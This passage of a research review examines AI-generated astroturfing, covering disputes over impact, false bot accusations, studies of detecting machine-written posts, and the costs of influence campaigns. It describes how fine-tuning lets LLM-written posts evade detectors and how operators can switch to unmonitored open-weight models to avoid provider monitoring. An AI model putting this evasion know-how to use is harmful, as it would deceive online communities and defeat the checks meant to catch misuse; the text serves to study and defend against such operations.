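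People who investigate campaigns have reached similar conclusions. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, warns that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*." Before the 2022 US midterm elections, Twitter removed six networks that it had linked to China and Iran. They had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. These networks came before ChatGPT, so they show that the bottleneck existed but not whether AI has since removed it.

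Sadek and Fulde-Hardy studied campaigns that used AI and found that it helped them produce more content faster, but didn't improve the quality or win much of a real audience. They judge the early expectations "largely overstated". But poor quality is little reassurance, because models keep improving. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. The argument about attention doesn't depend on fake posts being badly written.

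Simon and Altay's argument fits some influence operations better than others. They are writing mainly about misinformation in national elections, not about astroturfing. Residents come across fake neighbours without looking for them, on a forum they already read, and on a small town's forum forty posts would get plenty of attention. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate. But an operator who wanted to influence a whole country this way would need believable accounts on thousands of small forums, which would again make distribution difficult.

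A persona might also earn trust by spending months in a community. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned chatbots that pose as real people and form relationships before spreading misinformation, but set the idea aside in a footnote as "entirely speculative at the moment". Their early case therefore doesn't cover this idea, which is now central to the swarm argument. They also warned that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive news media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

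AI may offer another way around the shortage of trust. In October 2026, a Russia-linked video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give a falsehood credibility that no social media post could. An operation that gets its story into a chatbot's answers benefits from the trust people place in the chatbot, much as it would if a careless newspaper printed the story, so it doesn't need a believable persona.

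### Real people who look fake

Suppose the town forum's moderators discover the forty accounts and announce it. A week later, a resident joins the forum to complain that the closure will make it harder to drive an elderly parent to hospital. The newcomer is angry and repeats the accurate point about the bus route. Many readers will assume the newcomer is part of the same operation, and supporters of the closure now have an easy way to dismiss every opponent.

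People who disagree about much else share the worry that suspicion and overreaction could do as much harm as the fakes. Schroeder and colleagues accept much of this view. They expect readers to mistake real users for bots, and some people to make such accusations dishonestly to discredit opponents. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, because it can spread as much confusion as a successful deception. Similarly, Goldstein says in the McCourt School interview that propagandists sometimes want people to give up on a topic altogether, and that news of fake accounts can help bring that about.

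Training a model on a community's own posts makes false accusations more likely, because the fakes closely resemble typical members and any rule of thumb that catches them will catch real members too. Genuine campaigns can also look coordinated. When a council announces a road closure, many people may join a forum on the same evening and repeat the same complaints, perhaps because a residents' association has asked them to. Schroeder and colleagues concede that such bursts are hard to tell from malicious coordination.

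Simon and Altay also cite an analysis that combined studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. On average, the participants were good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. If readers already doubt too much, a general warning that anything might be fake could make their judgement worse. Simon and Altay see the alarm about AI as one of a long series of panics about new technology, fed by people's habit of thinking that others are easier to fool than they are. They think the alarm draws attention away from older threats to elections, such as laws and practices that keep people from voting.

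Fear of influence operations may also help to create them. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, told the Lawfare podcast that many Russian contractors and other players are in the field because of a "collective fear of influence operations", and described the result as a feedback loop. A contractor seeking a government's money might, for example, point to alarm abroad as proof of success, whether or not anyone read the posts.

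Countermeasures also have drawbacks, and identity checks are the clearest case. Requiring every user to prove their identity would make fake crowds harder to create. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks endanger privacy, and that operators can hijack verified accounts. Rules requiring real identities may also endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely. The researchers still favour stronger ways to establish who is posting, with protection for anonymous users.

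The concern extends beyond politics. People who describe a cancer treatment or an eating disorder on a public forum may have good reasons to keep an employer or relatives from finding the posts. Requiring identity papers would remove the fake accounts that imitate these members, but it could also drive away some of the real ones, even if the platform promised never to reveal their names, because that promise depends on the platform's honesty and security.

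A platform can do harm even without requiring users to prove their identity. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if machine-written posts fill people's feeds, both readers and ranking software may rely on follower counts, verification badges and fame as signs of trust. This would benefit celebrities and politicians, and make it harder for an ordinary resident with few followers to be heard when complaining about a road.

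### Where the views part

The swarm argument depends on fake members passing as real ones and on their accounts not appearing coordinated. If nobody can tell fake members from real ones, the danger of false accusations also grows, so evidence of good imitation supports both worries. It does much less to weaken the argument about attention, because a post that nobody reads has no effect even if it is undetectable.

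Everyone agrees that text has become cheap, but they dispute how much of a campaign's budget ever went to writing. If most of the money goes on obtaining accounts, building an audience and replacing what platforms remove, free text saves little. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to take over much of that other work too, which would save far more than the early warnings about text alone implied.

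Actual use is harder to establish because researchers can only examine campaigns that someone has caught. Leaked documents indicate that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, claims to use AI to profile people and write messages tailored to them. By November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale campaign of that kind. A swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be among the last to be caught. But the lack of evidence doesn't support the swarm argument either, since we would also expect it if no such swarm existed.

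The disagreement about effect is partly about what to measure. Simon and Altay mostly ask whether AI content changes beliefs or votes. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University think this can miss the purpose of an operation. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), which interviews them both, Linvill says that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 tries to change what people talk about. The campaign made up stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, buying things such as a luxury car, and paid influencers to pass them to communities inclined to believe them. In the week after each of 11 stories appeared, an average of about 8% of the posts about Zelenskyy on X were about that story. Politicians may then mistake the conversation for public opinion, even if nobody has changed their mind. Storm-1516's success weakens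 the view that an operation has to persuade people. It also supports the view that distribution matters, because the campaign relied on influencers with existing audiences.

How much burden people will accept from countermeasures depends on their answers to the other questions. Someone who expects thousands of durable personas may accept identity checks that seem absurd to someone who expects unread spam. Exaggeration can distort the choice. In August 2026, X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and strain on the grid. A reader who remembers only the larger number may wrongly dismiss a neighbour who complains about a data centre.

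Measures milder than identity checks also meet resistance. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that studied the 2020 US election and passed some reports to platforms. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, has accused the department's former Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" for its dealings with the project. DiResta, who has a stake in the dispute, replies that the center sent 15 relevant tips, that the researchers thought nine worth showing to a platform, and that none contained a request to censor anything.

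## Whether readers or software can spot the text

A fake member can pass as real only if neither readers nor detection software can tell its posts from real ones. Researchers have tested both, usually by mixing machine-written posts with real ones and counting how many each sorts correctly. Most of these tests use equal numbers of the two kinds, so guessing would be right about half the time.

### How text detectors work

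A text detector is software that estimates from the words alone whether a machine wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model tends to pick words that it rates as likely, while people stray from the likeliest word more often. The detector runs the text through a language model and records how probable each word was, given the words before it. For a text of *n* words, the simplest score is the average

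(1/*n*) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability of the word wᵢ after all the earlier words. After "The council wants to close Mill", the word "Street" has a probability close to 1, so its logarithm is close to 0. An unexpected word has a low probability and pulls the average down. If the average stays above a chosen threshold, the text is suspiciously predictable and the detector flags it. A more refined method, Fast-DetectGPT, checks whether the words in the text are more probable than the alternatives that could have stood in their place.

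These scores work best when the probabilities come from the same model that wrote the text, but an investigator seldom knows which model wrote it. A detector called Binoculars avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities from two public models.

Other detectors are classifiers. Their developers take a small language model, give it thousands of texts labelled as human or machine-written, and adjust its weights until it sorts them well. A classifier can pick up any regular difference between the two groups, including ones nobody had thought to look for. But it learns the patterns of the models in its training examples, and may miss text from a model that writes differently.

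Generated text on social media is hard for both readers and software to spot. A twenty-word post contains little evidence, and people online write in so many ways that almost any oddity could have come from a human writer.

### What fine-tuning does to detection

To test detectors on the kind of posts an astroturfer might produce, Dawkins and colleagues collected 11,000 real tweets on eleven controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. All the tweets dated from before March 2022, when few could have come from a language model. The researchers then had four models from OpenAI and Meta, along with copies of those models fine-tuned on other tweets, write tweets that took the same positions on the same topics. Together with paraphrases and variations of the real tweets, these came to 505,159 machine-written posts.

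The researchers first tested eight detectors under favourable conditions. Where a model was public, the predictability detectors could use probabilities from the model that had written the posts, and a classifier could train on labelled posts from that model. The classifier did best. The researchers then tested detectors without extra training, as an outsider would use them, and finally tested human readers.

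| Who or what judged the posts | Correct on GPT-4o | Correct on fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on that model's own posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, with its standard threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The classifier's 71.6% looks worse when false alarms must be rare. When the researchers set its threshold to flag only 1% of real tweets, it still caught every post from the original GPT-4o but only 12.9% of those from the fine-tuned copy.

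Dawkins and colleagues also lowered the classifier's score by removing links and mentions of other users from all the tweets. The fine-tuned models were bad at inventing these, and the researchers assumed that a competent operator would add realistic ones separately. With the links and mentions left in, the classifier was right 79.2% of the time, so an operator who kept the invented ones would be easier to catch than the headline figure implies.

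An investigator without access to the operator's model might build a similar one and train a detector on its posts. Dawkins and colleagues tried this with sister models, fine-tuned from the same original on a smaller or larger sample of the same tweets. For one small Llama model, a classifier trained on its own posts was right 86.4% of the time, and one trained on its sister's posts was right 78.2% of the time. For the two fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, which were already harder to detect, training on the sister's posts lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 66.7% for one and from 71.9% to 69.4% for the other. The predictability detectors benefited even less from a sister model. For three of the four fine-tuned Llama models, Fast-DetectGPT worked better with probabilities from the original model than with the sister's.

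The likely reason is that fine-tuning removes the habits that models share. Unmodified models tend to write long tweets and overuse emojis, so a classifier trained on GPT-4o's posts was also right 94% of the time on posts from a Llama model. Fine-tuning leaves only fainter traces, which seem to differ from one round of training to the next even when the training tweets are the same. A classifier that had learned the shared habits from unmodified models was right only 50–56% of the time on posts from fine-tuned ones.

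Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible unless the defender has the exact model. This conclusion is slightly stronger than their classifier results support, since 78% is well above guessing. But the sister models shared almost everything with their targets, whereas a real investigator wouldn't know which tweets the operator had used, which model they had started from, or what instructions the model had received.

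The human readers were 250 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each sorted 30 tweets. Some saw posts from the original GPT-4o and others from the fine-tuned copy. The researchers planted two tweets containing obvious chatbot phrases, such as a statement that an AI assistant has no personal opinions, and discarded the answers of the 94 people who took at least one of these for human writing. The remaining 156 said they had looked for formal language, correct grammar, too many emojis and generic content. Those clues helped them judge the original model's posts but misled them about the fine-tuned copy's.

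More than a third of the recruits missed a chatbot announcing itself, so they may not have been very attentive. People who care about a forum might do better. The models' task was also easier than imitating a community, because they only had to match Twitter's general style and the readers judged each tweet without knowing its supposed author. A model that imitated one community might be harder to spot because it used the right in-jokes, or easier because it overused them, as the most recognisable of the *RedditPersona* models perhaps did.

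### Similar figures, opposite conclusions

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues ran a comparable test and drew a more comforting conclusion. They had nine open-weight models write replies in the style of particular users to real messages on X, Bluesky and a politics forum on Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell those replies from human ones. At first the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. It was still right 70–80% of the time after the researchers improved the prompts, fine-tuned the models and selected the most human-looking of several replies.

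Several clues remained after these efforts. Hashtags and emojis mattered less than before, but average word length became the most useful sign on all three platforms. The replies also differed from human ones in toxicity and in how much emotion they expressed. A reader could notice that a thread lacked anger but would probably not notice the average word length of a single post, which may be one reason software still detected the text better than people did.

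Dawkins and colleagues' best classifier was right 71.6% of the time on fine-tuned GPT-4o, which is within the range Pagan and colleagues report. Yet Pagan and colleagues describe the models as "reliably distinguishable from human users", while Dawkins and colleagues call the models' posts "virtually undetectable in a real-world scenario". They reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what data the defender has. Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on correctly labelled replies from each model. Dawkins and colleagues did the same to get 71.6%, but treated that figure as an upper limit, and accuracy fell when they removed this advantage. Pagan and colleagues were mainly asking whether models can stand in for people in social research, where a difference still matters even if only a specially trained classifier can find it. A platform facing an unknown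 operator is in the position Dawkins and colleagues describe.

Fine-tuning made posts much harder to detect in Dawkins and colleagues' study but had mixed effects in Pagan and colleagues'. This is partly because Dawkins and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a simple request for a tweet, whereas Pagan and colleagues added it to prompts that already included the user's past replies, which left less room for improvement. Fine-tuning also made the most difference to models already trained as chatbots, and all of Dawkins and colleagues' models were of that type. Chatbot training seems to leave a recognisable style. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that two commercial detectors rated text from models without such training as far more human.

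Imitation worked best on X and worst on Reddit, where posts tend to be longer and conversational habits more varied. Forums are more like Reddit than like X, so they may be somewhat harder to imitate.

### Whole discussions

An astroturfing campaign might fill an entire thread, and readers might notice something wrong with the conversation even if each comment looked fine. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 203 people. The researchers took real Reddit discussions from December 2023 about subjects such as food, relationships and sport, and had a model replace every comment with one of about the same length in the same position. Participants saw the real and artificial threads side by side, knew that one was artificial, and had to pick the real one.

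People were right 61% of the time, and did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Meta's Llama 3 70B (56%). Neither model had been fine-tuned or given sample comments or personas. People did somewhat better on threads with eight comments than on threads with one, but they were close to chance on threads with sixteen, perhaps because they had stopped reading carefully.

Bouleimen and colleagues also asked participants how they had recognised the machine-written comments, and analysed the answers of the 58 people who got at least 80% right. More than four in five mentioned style, for instance that the comments were too formal, too polite or free of irony. About a fifth noticed that the artificial users lacked personality and agreed with one another too much, which is easiest to notice in a conversation.

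Readers chose the wrong thread 39% of the time. Readers who could see no difference between the two threads would have been wrong half the time, so the models had not become indistinguishable from people. The researchers point out that 39% is still above the 30% often used as the pass mark in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. The readers also knew that one thread was artificial and had the real one next to it, while someone scrolling through the Mill Street thread has no warning and nothing to compare it with.

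### Newer models on both sides

Both imitation and detection have improved since GPT-4o and Llama 3 came out in 2024. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) prompted two newer open-weight models to imitate 6,326 real users of Reddit and the messaging service Telegram, in 17 languages. Each model wrote replies that these users might have posted at particular points in real discussions. The researchers then trained classifiers on pairs of real and imitated messages.

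The researchers report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen machine-written post than to a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. They also tested their classifiers, and two trained on other teams' data, on posts from a set of real Twitter bots.

| What the classifier learned from | AUC on similar posts | AUC on posts from real bots |
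|---|---|---|
| Imitations of real users | 0.969 | 0.714 |
| Rephrased social media posts (the MultiSocial dataset) | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| Polished and expanded online texts (the OSM-Det detector) | 0.999 | 0.620 |

All three look excellent on posts like the ones they learned from, and all three do much worse on posts that someone else's software wrote for its own purposes. Training on realistic imitations helped, but didn't close the gap. The bots weren't difficult targets either. They were running in 2023 or earlier, and the researchers who had collected them could identify them only because they had posted messages that gave them away. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that more advanced bots could be considerably harder to detect. (Their results improved greatly when they scored an account on many posts together.)

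Short posts were harder to detect than long ones in this test too. The best classifier's AUC was 0.99 for messages over 150 characters and 0.92 for messages under 50. Posts from the larger of the two models were slightly harder to detect than posts from the smaller one, whereas Pagan and colleagues found that a large Llama model was no more convincing than small ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues used models from different companies, so size may not explain the difference between the two.

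Trokhymovych and colleagues did not test fine-tuned imitators because they considered fine-tuning too resource-intensive for operators to use widely. Dawkins and colleagues think it is cheap and easy enough that any reasonably capable operator would do it. If they are right, the AUC of 0.969 was measured against weaker imitators than capable operators would use.

Detection now works very well on longer texts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked leading models whether a person or a machine had written each of 36,427 documents, including essays, news articles, stories and reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written documents, as did Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.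 This ability is recent, since on a smaller sample GPT-4o scored 55% at judging who had written the prose, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 94%.

These results overturn the old advice that asking a chatbot whether a chatbot wrote something is useless. It is unclear whether they apply to forum posts, because the documents averaged 751 words, several times the length of most comments, and the main comparison did not include models fine-tuned to imitate a community. According to Desai and colleagues, checking at this quality costs $27 per 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A literary prize could easily afford that, but it would be very expensive for a platform with millions of posts a day.

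The same models have become better imitators. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran models' imitations of ordinary writers through GPTZero, which never classified more than 55% of them as human and often classified fewer than 20% that way. It classified nearly everything by GPT-4o as machine-written, so it may have been especially good at detecting text from OpenAI's models. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 565 Reddit users without giving it any samples of their writing, then asked the same model who had written each comment. Of the users it had identified from their real comments, it named 45% as the author of at least one of two imitations. It named none of the users it had no knowledge of and had not identified from their real comments.

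The prolific members of a forum, whose posts the model has probably seen in training, are the easiest to impersonate. But only a model judged these imitations, and its task was to attribute each comment to a person, not to decide whether a person had written it. A friend of the impersonated member might have recognized the comments as fake immediately.

### When a flag is wrong

How much a detector's accuracy is worth depends on the base rate, meaning the share of machine-written posts among all the posts it checks. Suppose that a share *b* of posts is machine-written, and that the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones. The share of flagged posts that really are machine-written is then

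*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, and Dawkins and colleagues' best classifier were right 71.6% of the time on both human and machine-written posts, it would catch about 72 of the machine-written posts. It would also wrongly flag about 2,812 of the 9,900 human posts. Only 2.5% of the flagged posts would be machine-written, so a moderator who deleted everything flagged would remove about 39 human posts for every machine-written one.

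| Detector | Machine-written posts caught, of 100 | Human posts flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier on fine-tuned GPT-4o | 72 | 2,812 | 2.5% |
| The same classifier, with false alarms held to 1% | 13 | 99 | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if it did as well as on long English documents | 97 | 1 | 99% |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be right but lets most of the fakes through. The last row shows the value of a very low false-alarm rate, but that advantage is fragile. On news articles published after its release, Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram had labelled as human. Some of the flagged articles may have come from newer models. But if all the flags were mistakes and the same rate applied here, Gemini would flag about 50 human posts, and only two-thirds of its flags would be right.

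A moderator can make a classifier's flags more reliable by using it on threads where fake posts are common. If 40 of the 100 posts in the Mill Street thread are fake, the 71.6% classifier would correctly flag about 29 of them and wrongly flag about 17 of the 60 genuine posts. Most of its flags would be right, but the moderator would need some other reason to suspect the thread in the first place.

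Dawkins and colleagues caution that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more than others, and cite earlier work by Liang and colleagues that found a bias against people who write English as a second language. This may be because people with smaller vocabularies use common words in common patterns, which detectors that score predictability treat as evidence of a machine. On a town forum, an immigrant who objects to the road closure could therefore be more likely than other residents to be mistaken for a bot. Desai and colleagues found almost no false alarms, which is encouraging, but they left texts in other languages out of that count.

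Second-language writers also have good reason to use AI. A resident might write a complaint in poor English and ask a chatbot to correct it. A detector may correctly flag the wording as AI-generated, but the complaint still expresses a real person's opinion. Researchers disagree on when such a text becomes machine-written. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that a model had edited, even if it had changed only 2% of the words, while Pangram applies its label only when the editing exceeds a threshold.

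The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. If the car-park employee types all forty posts by hand, even a perfect text detector would pass them, because a human wrote them, though the crowd they imitate is fake. Text detection is useful against astroturfing only as one clue among several, which is how Dawkins and colleagues recommend using it. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any punishment.

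Even a good detector also needs continued work to stay accurate. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a system that already runs at large scale and keeps collecting new examples from the platform. Even so, its developers say it reacts to new models after they appear and may lag behind them.

### A trial with a community's own moderators

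None of the readers in these experiments belonged to the community whose posts they were judging. They were paid strangers who wouldn't know that members of a breast cancer forum write "DH", that a certain regular would never defend the council, or that everyone argued about helmets last spring. Chu and colleagues' annotator knew the subject but wasn't asked to tell machine-written tweets from real ones.

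A more decisive trial would fine-tune a current model on one forum's posts, with the members' consent, and test whether the forum's own moderators could spot its writing. The moderators would read closed copies of old threads in which the model had written a few of the comments. They wouldn't be told how many, because moderators who expect half the comments to be fake read differently than they do in their normal work. The researchers would count both the fakes missed and the members wrongly accused, with separate figures for newcomers and second-language writers. Moderators from an unrelated forum would read the same threads to show how much inside knowledge helps. The researchers would also run a detector that has no access to the model on those threads.

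If the forum's moderators caught most of the fake comments and wrongly accused few real members, a small community with attentive regulars would have a defence that the published figures don't measure. If they did no better than the outsiders, Schroeder and colleagues' premise of human-level mimicry would have support it now lacks, at least for single comments. Keeping a persona consistent over months is harder than faking a single comment, and a trial of that would have to run for months.

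## How much cheaper a campaign becomes

Convincing machine-written posts help a propagandist only if they cost less, or achieve more, than the posts the campaign could already buy. Outsiders almost never see how an influence operation spends its money, so estimates of the saving rely on job advertisements, press reports and guesses about how fast people work. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was an early attempt to calculate the saving from these sources.

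### The cost of a usable post

Musser first estimates the cost of human writers. If a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*L*. Reports on Russian operations put wages between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. Expected output also varied widely. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, while the Internet Research Agency expected five or six tweets an hour from staff who ran Twitter accounts. Across these ranges, a post costs between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites a later report that workers at Russian troll farms earn $660 a month for 100 comments a day, which comes to 22 cents a comment if they work every day.

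A language model writes a draft for a fraction of a cent, but somebody usually has to read it before it goes out. If generating a draft costs *g*, reviewing it costs *r*, and a share *u* of drafts is good enough to post, then

cost per usable post = (*g* + *r*) / *u*

Dividing by *u* accounts for rejected drafts. If one draft in four is usable, the operator pays to generate and review four drafts for every post.

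Nobody had measured how quickly propagandists review drafts, so Musser assumed, based on studies of programmers who accept or reject a model's suggestions, that reviewing is two to ten times as fast as writing. Because generating drafts is so cheap, the share that must be usable to break even depends mostly on this speed. A reviewer who can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post needs at least one usable draft in four to break even. Over 10,000 random combinations of the inputs, the break-even share averaged 25%, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%.

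If 75% of a model's drafts are usable, the cost per post falls by more than two-thirds. A campaign of ten million tweets would save about $3 million on average, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates that networks tied to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than ten million tweets by the end of 2021. But much of the Saudi material was automated quotations from the Quran, which a language model would hardly have made cheaper.

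Musser also asked whether companies could make misuse expensive by monitoring how people use their models. When a company closes a propagandist's account, a worker needs perhaps half an hour to two hours to regain access, at an average cost of about $7. If the only alternative were human writers, the company would have to catch about 4% of all outputs before a model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time stopped saving the propagandist money.

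An operator can also switch to an open-weight model, which no company monitors, so monitoring can't cost the operator more than the loss from using a slightly worse model. Musser estimates that loss at under $250,000 over ten million tweets if the open model performs 90% as well. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure is $740,000 when 75% of the monitored model's output is usable and 70% of the open model's is. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because the second loss is larger even though the models are closer in quality, but both are far below the $3 million saved.

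### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a human-written post costs 50 cents, while a machine draft costs a tenth of a cent to generate and 5 cents to review. If 25% of drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 20 cents. If 80% are usable, each costs about 6 cents. If writing makes up 30% of the original budget, and accounts, distribution and management make up the rest, the whole campaign becomes 18% cheaper in the first case and 26% cheaper in the second.

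The review cost of 5 cents assumes that people review ten times as fast as they write, which is the top of Musser's range. This generous assumption is why the model in this example would break even at about 10% usable output instead of 25%. The lower half of the table assumes that reviewing is only twice as fast as writing.

| Cost to review a draft | Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Change in writing costs | Change in whole budget |
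|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 25% | $0.20 | −59% | −18% |
| $0.05 | 80% | $0.06 | −87% | −26% |
| $0.25 | 25% | $1.00 | +101% | +30% |
| $0.25 | 80% | $0.31 | −37% | −11% |

Better imitation raises the share of text that is usable. When review is fast, raising that share from 25% to 80% saves another 8% of the original budget, and even perfect, free text would save only 30%. When review is slow, imitation matters much more because the weaker model isn't worth using.

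Slow review may be the more realistic case for a close-knit community. The car-park employee lives in the town and can tell at a glance which drafts would look odd on its forum, but a contractor in another country usually can't. A campaign that relies on such contractors must either hire a reviewer who knows the community, who probably costs more, or trust the model enough to post its drafts without checking them.

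An operator might also spend the same amount and post more. If $30 of a $100 budget goes to writing, it pays for 60 human-written posts. With a model and fast review, the same $30 would pay for about 147 posts if 25% of the output is usable, and about 470 if 80% is. But somebody has to post them, and forty residents who suddenly comment eight times as often would attract attention. The operator would probably need more accounts, paid for from the other $70.

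### What the inputs cost now

Fine-tuning adds very little to the cost of a campaign. Dawkins and colleagues spent 3 cents and ten minutes fine-tuning their smallest Llama model on 800 tweets. Their most expensive model, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, cost $26.11 and was also the hardest to detect. The same money would buy 52 human-written posts at 50 cents each. At that price per model, fine-tuning a separate one for each of a thousand forums would cost about $26,000, not counting the labour of collecting the examples. Many small forums may not have 2,000 suitable posts, though.

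In 2023, Musser put the cost of fine-tuning an open-weight model at $600 and calculated that this would be cheaper than using a similarly capable monitored model for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Training a new model from scratch would pay off only above roughly 410 million posts. A government that wants a model for propaganda therefore has little financial reason to train one from scratch.

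An operator can now generate text at home. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models write political replies to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight personas. All the models ran on ordinary commercial hardware, and one of them is built into Google's Chrome browser. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. Olejnik gives no cost in dollars, but an operator using this setup doesn't need to involve an outside company.

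Olejnik also replaced the human reviewers with another copy of one of the small models, which scored every reply for style, tone and political stance. This change could matter more for the budget. If an operator could rely on the model's scores, review would cost almost nothing, and the saving in the worked example would approach the full 30%. But Olejnik didn't compare those scores with people's, so a human reviewer might have rejected many replies that the model rated highly.

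Olejnik asked for replies of about 300 characters. Depending on the model, only 3–25% of replies to an original post and 20–59% of replies to another comment came within 20% of that length. An operator could shorten a long reply or post it anyway, so these figures aren't usable shares in Musser's sense, but they do show how much the usable share depends on what the operator will accept.

Accounts have market prices too. Many platforms require a code sent to a phone number to open an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index of these prices, which the researchers analysed in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States,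 $0.10 in Britain, $0.08 in Russia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face photo identity checks. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Failed verifications raise the cost of each working account, just as unusable drafts raise the cost of each usable post. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both charged 26 cents per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second.

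At the average British price, verifying the car-park employee's forty accounts would cost $4, while paying people to write one post for each would cost $20. The $4 covers only opening the accounts. The operator still has to give each one a history, keep the platform from removing it and replace it if that fails. The index doesn't measure those costs, so the $4 figure doesn't contradict Musser's remark that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing its content.

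The same researchers cite a 2022 study which found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. That is around 5 cents per comment, including writing and posting, before ChatGPT existed. An operator satisfied with those comments could save little on writing. Language models should save more where a campaign would otherwise need skilled writers, such as when it imitates a community with its own way of speaking.

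Reaching people can cost far more than writing the messages. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a political campaign would spend $48–$74 to persuade a voter through a chatbot conversation, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 through conventional campaigning. They also judged that conventional methods were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily get millions of voters to talk to its chatbot. A covert persona avoids some of the cost of reaching people by posting where they already talk.

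### DCWeekly before and after

The main field evidence comes from the website DCWeekly, which posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The site was part of a Russian operation that planted false stories about Ukraine, and it published them among ordinary-looking news. Until September 2023, its operators copied that news almost word for word from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September they began using AI to rewrite articles instead. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could date the change because searches for the site's sentences stopped finding originals, and because an article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

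Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, before the operation became public. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers chose that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

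The increase is hard to explain by the saving that Musser calculated, because copying an article costs even less than generating and reviewing one. A shortage of articles with the right slant probably held the site back. With AI, the operators could add the cynicism they wanted about Ukraine and NATO to a Fox News report, or translate a report from Russian state media. Notes from the model, accidentally left in the published text, show that it also scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

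To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. The program estimated what share *pᵢ* of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article is split more evenly among several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when the researchers used other numbers of topics. This measures how mixed each article is, but doesn't directly measure how many subjects the site covers. A site with one article each on football, taxes and the weather would score zero if each article kept to its subject.

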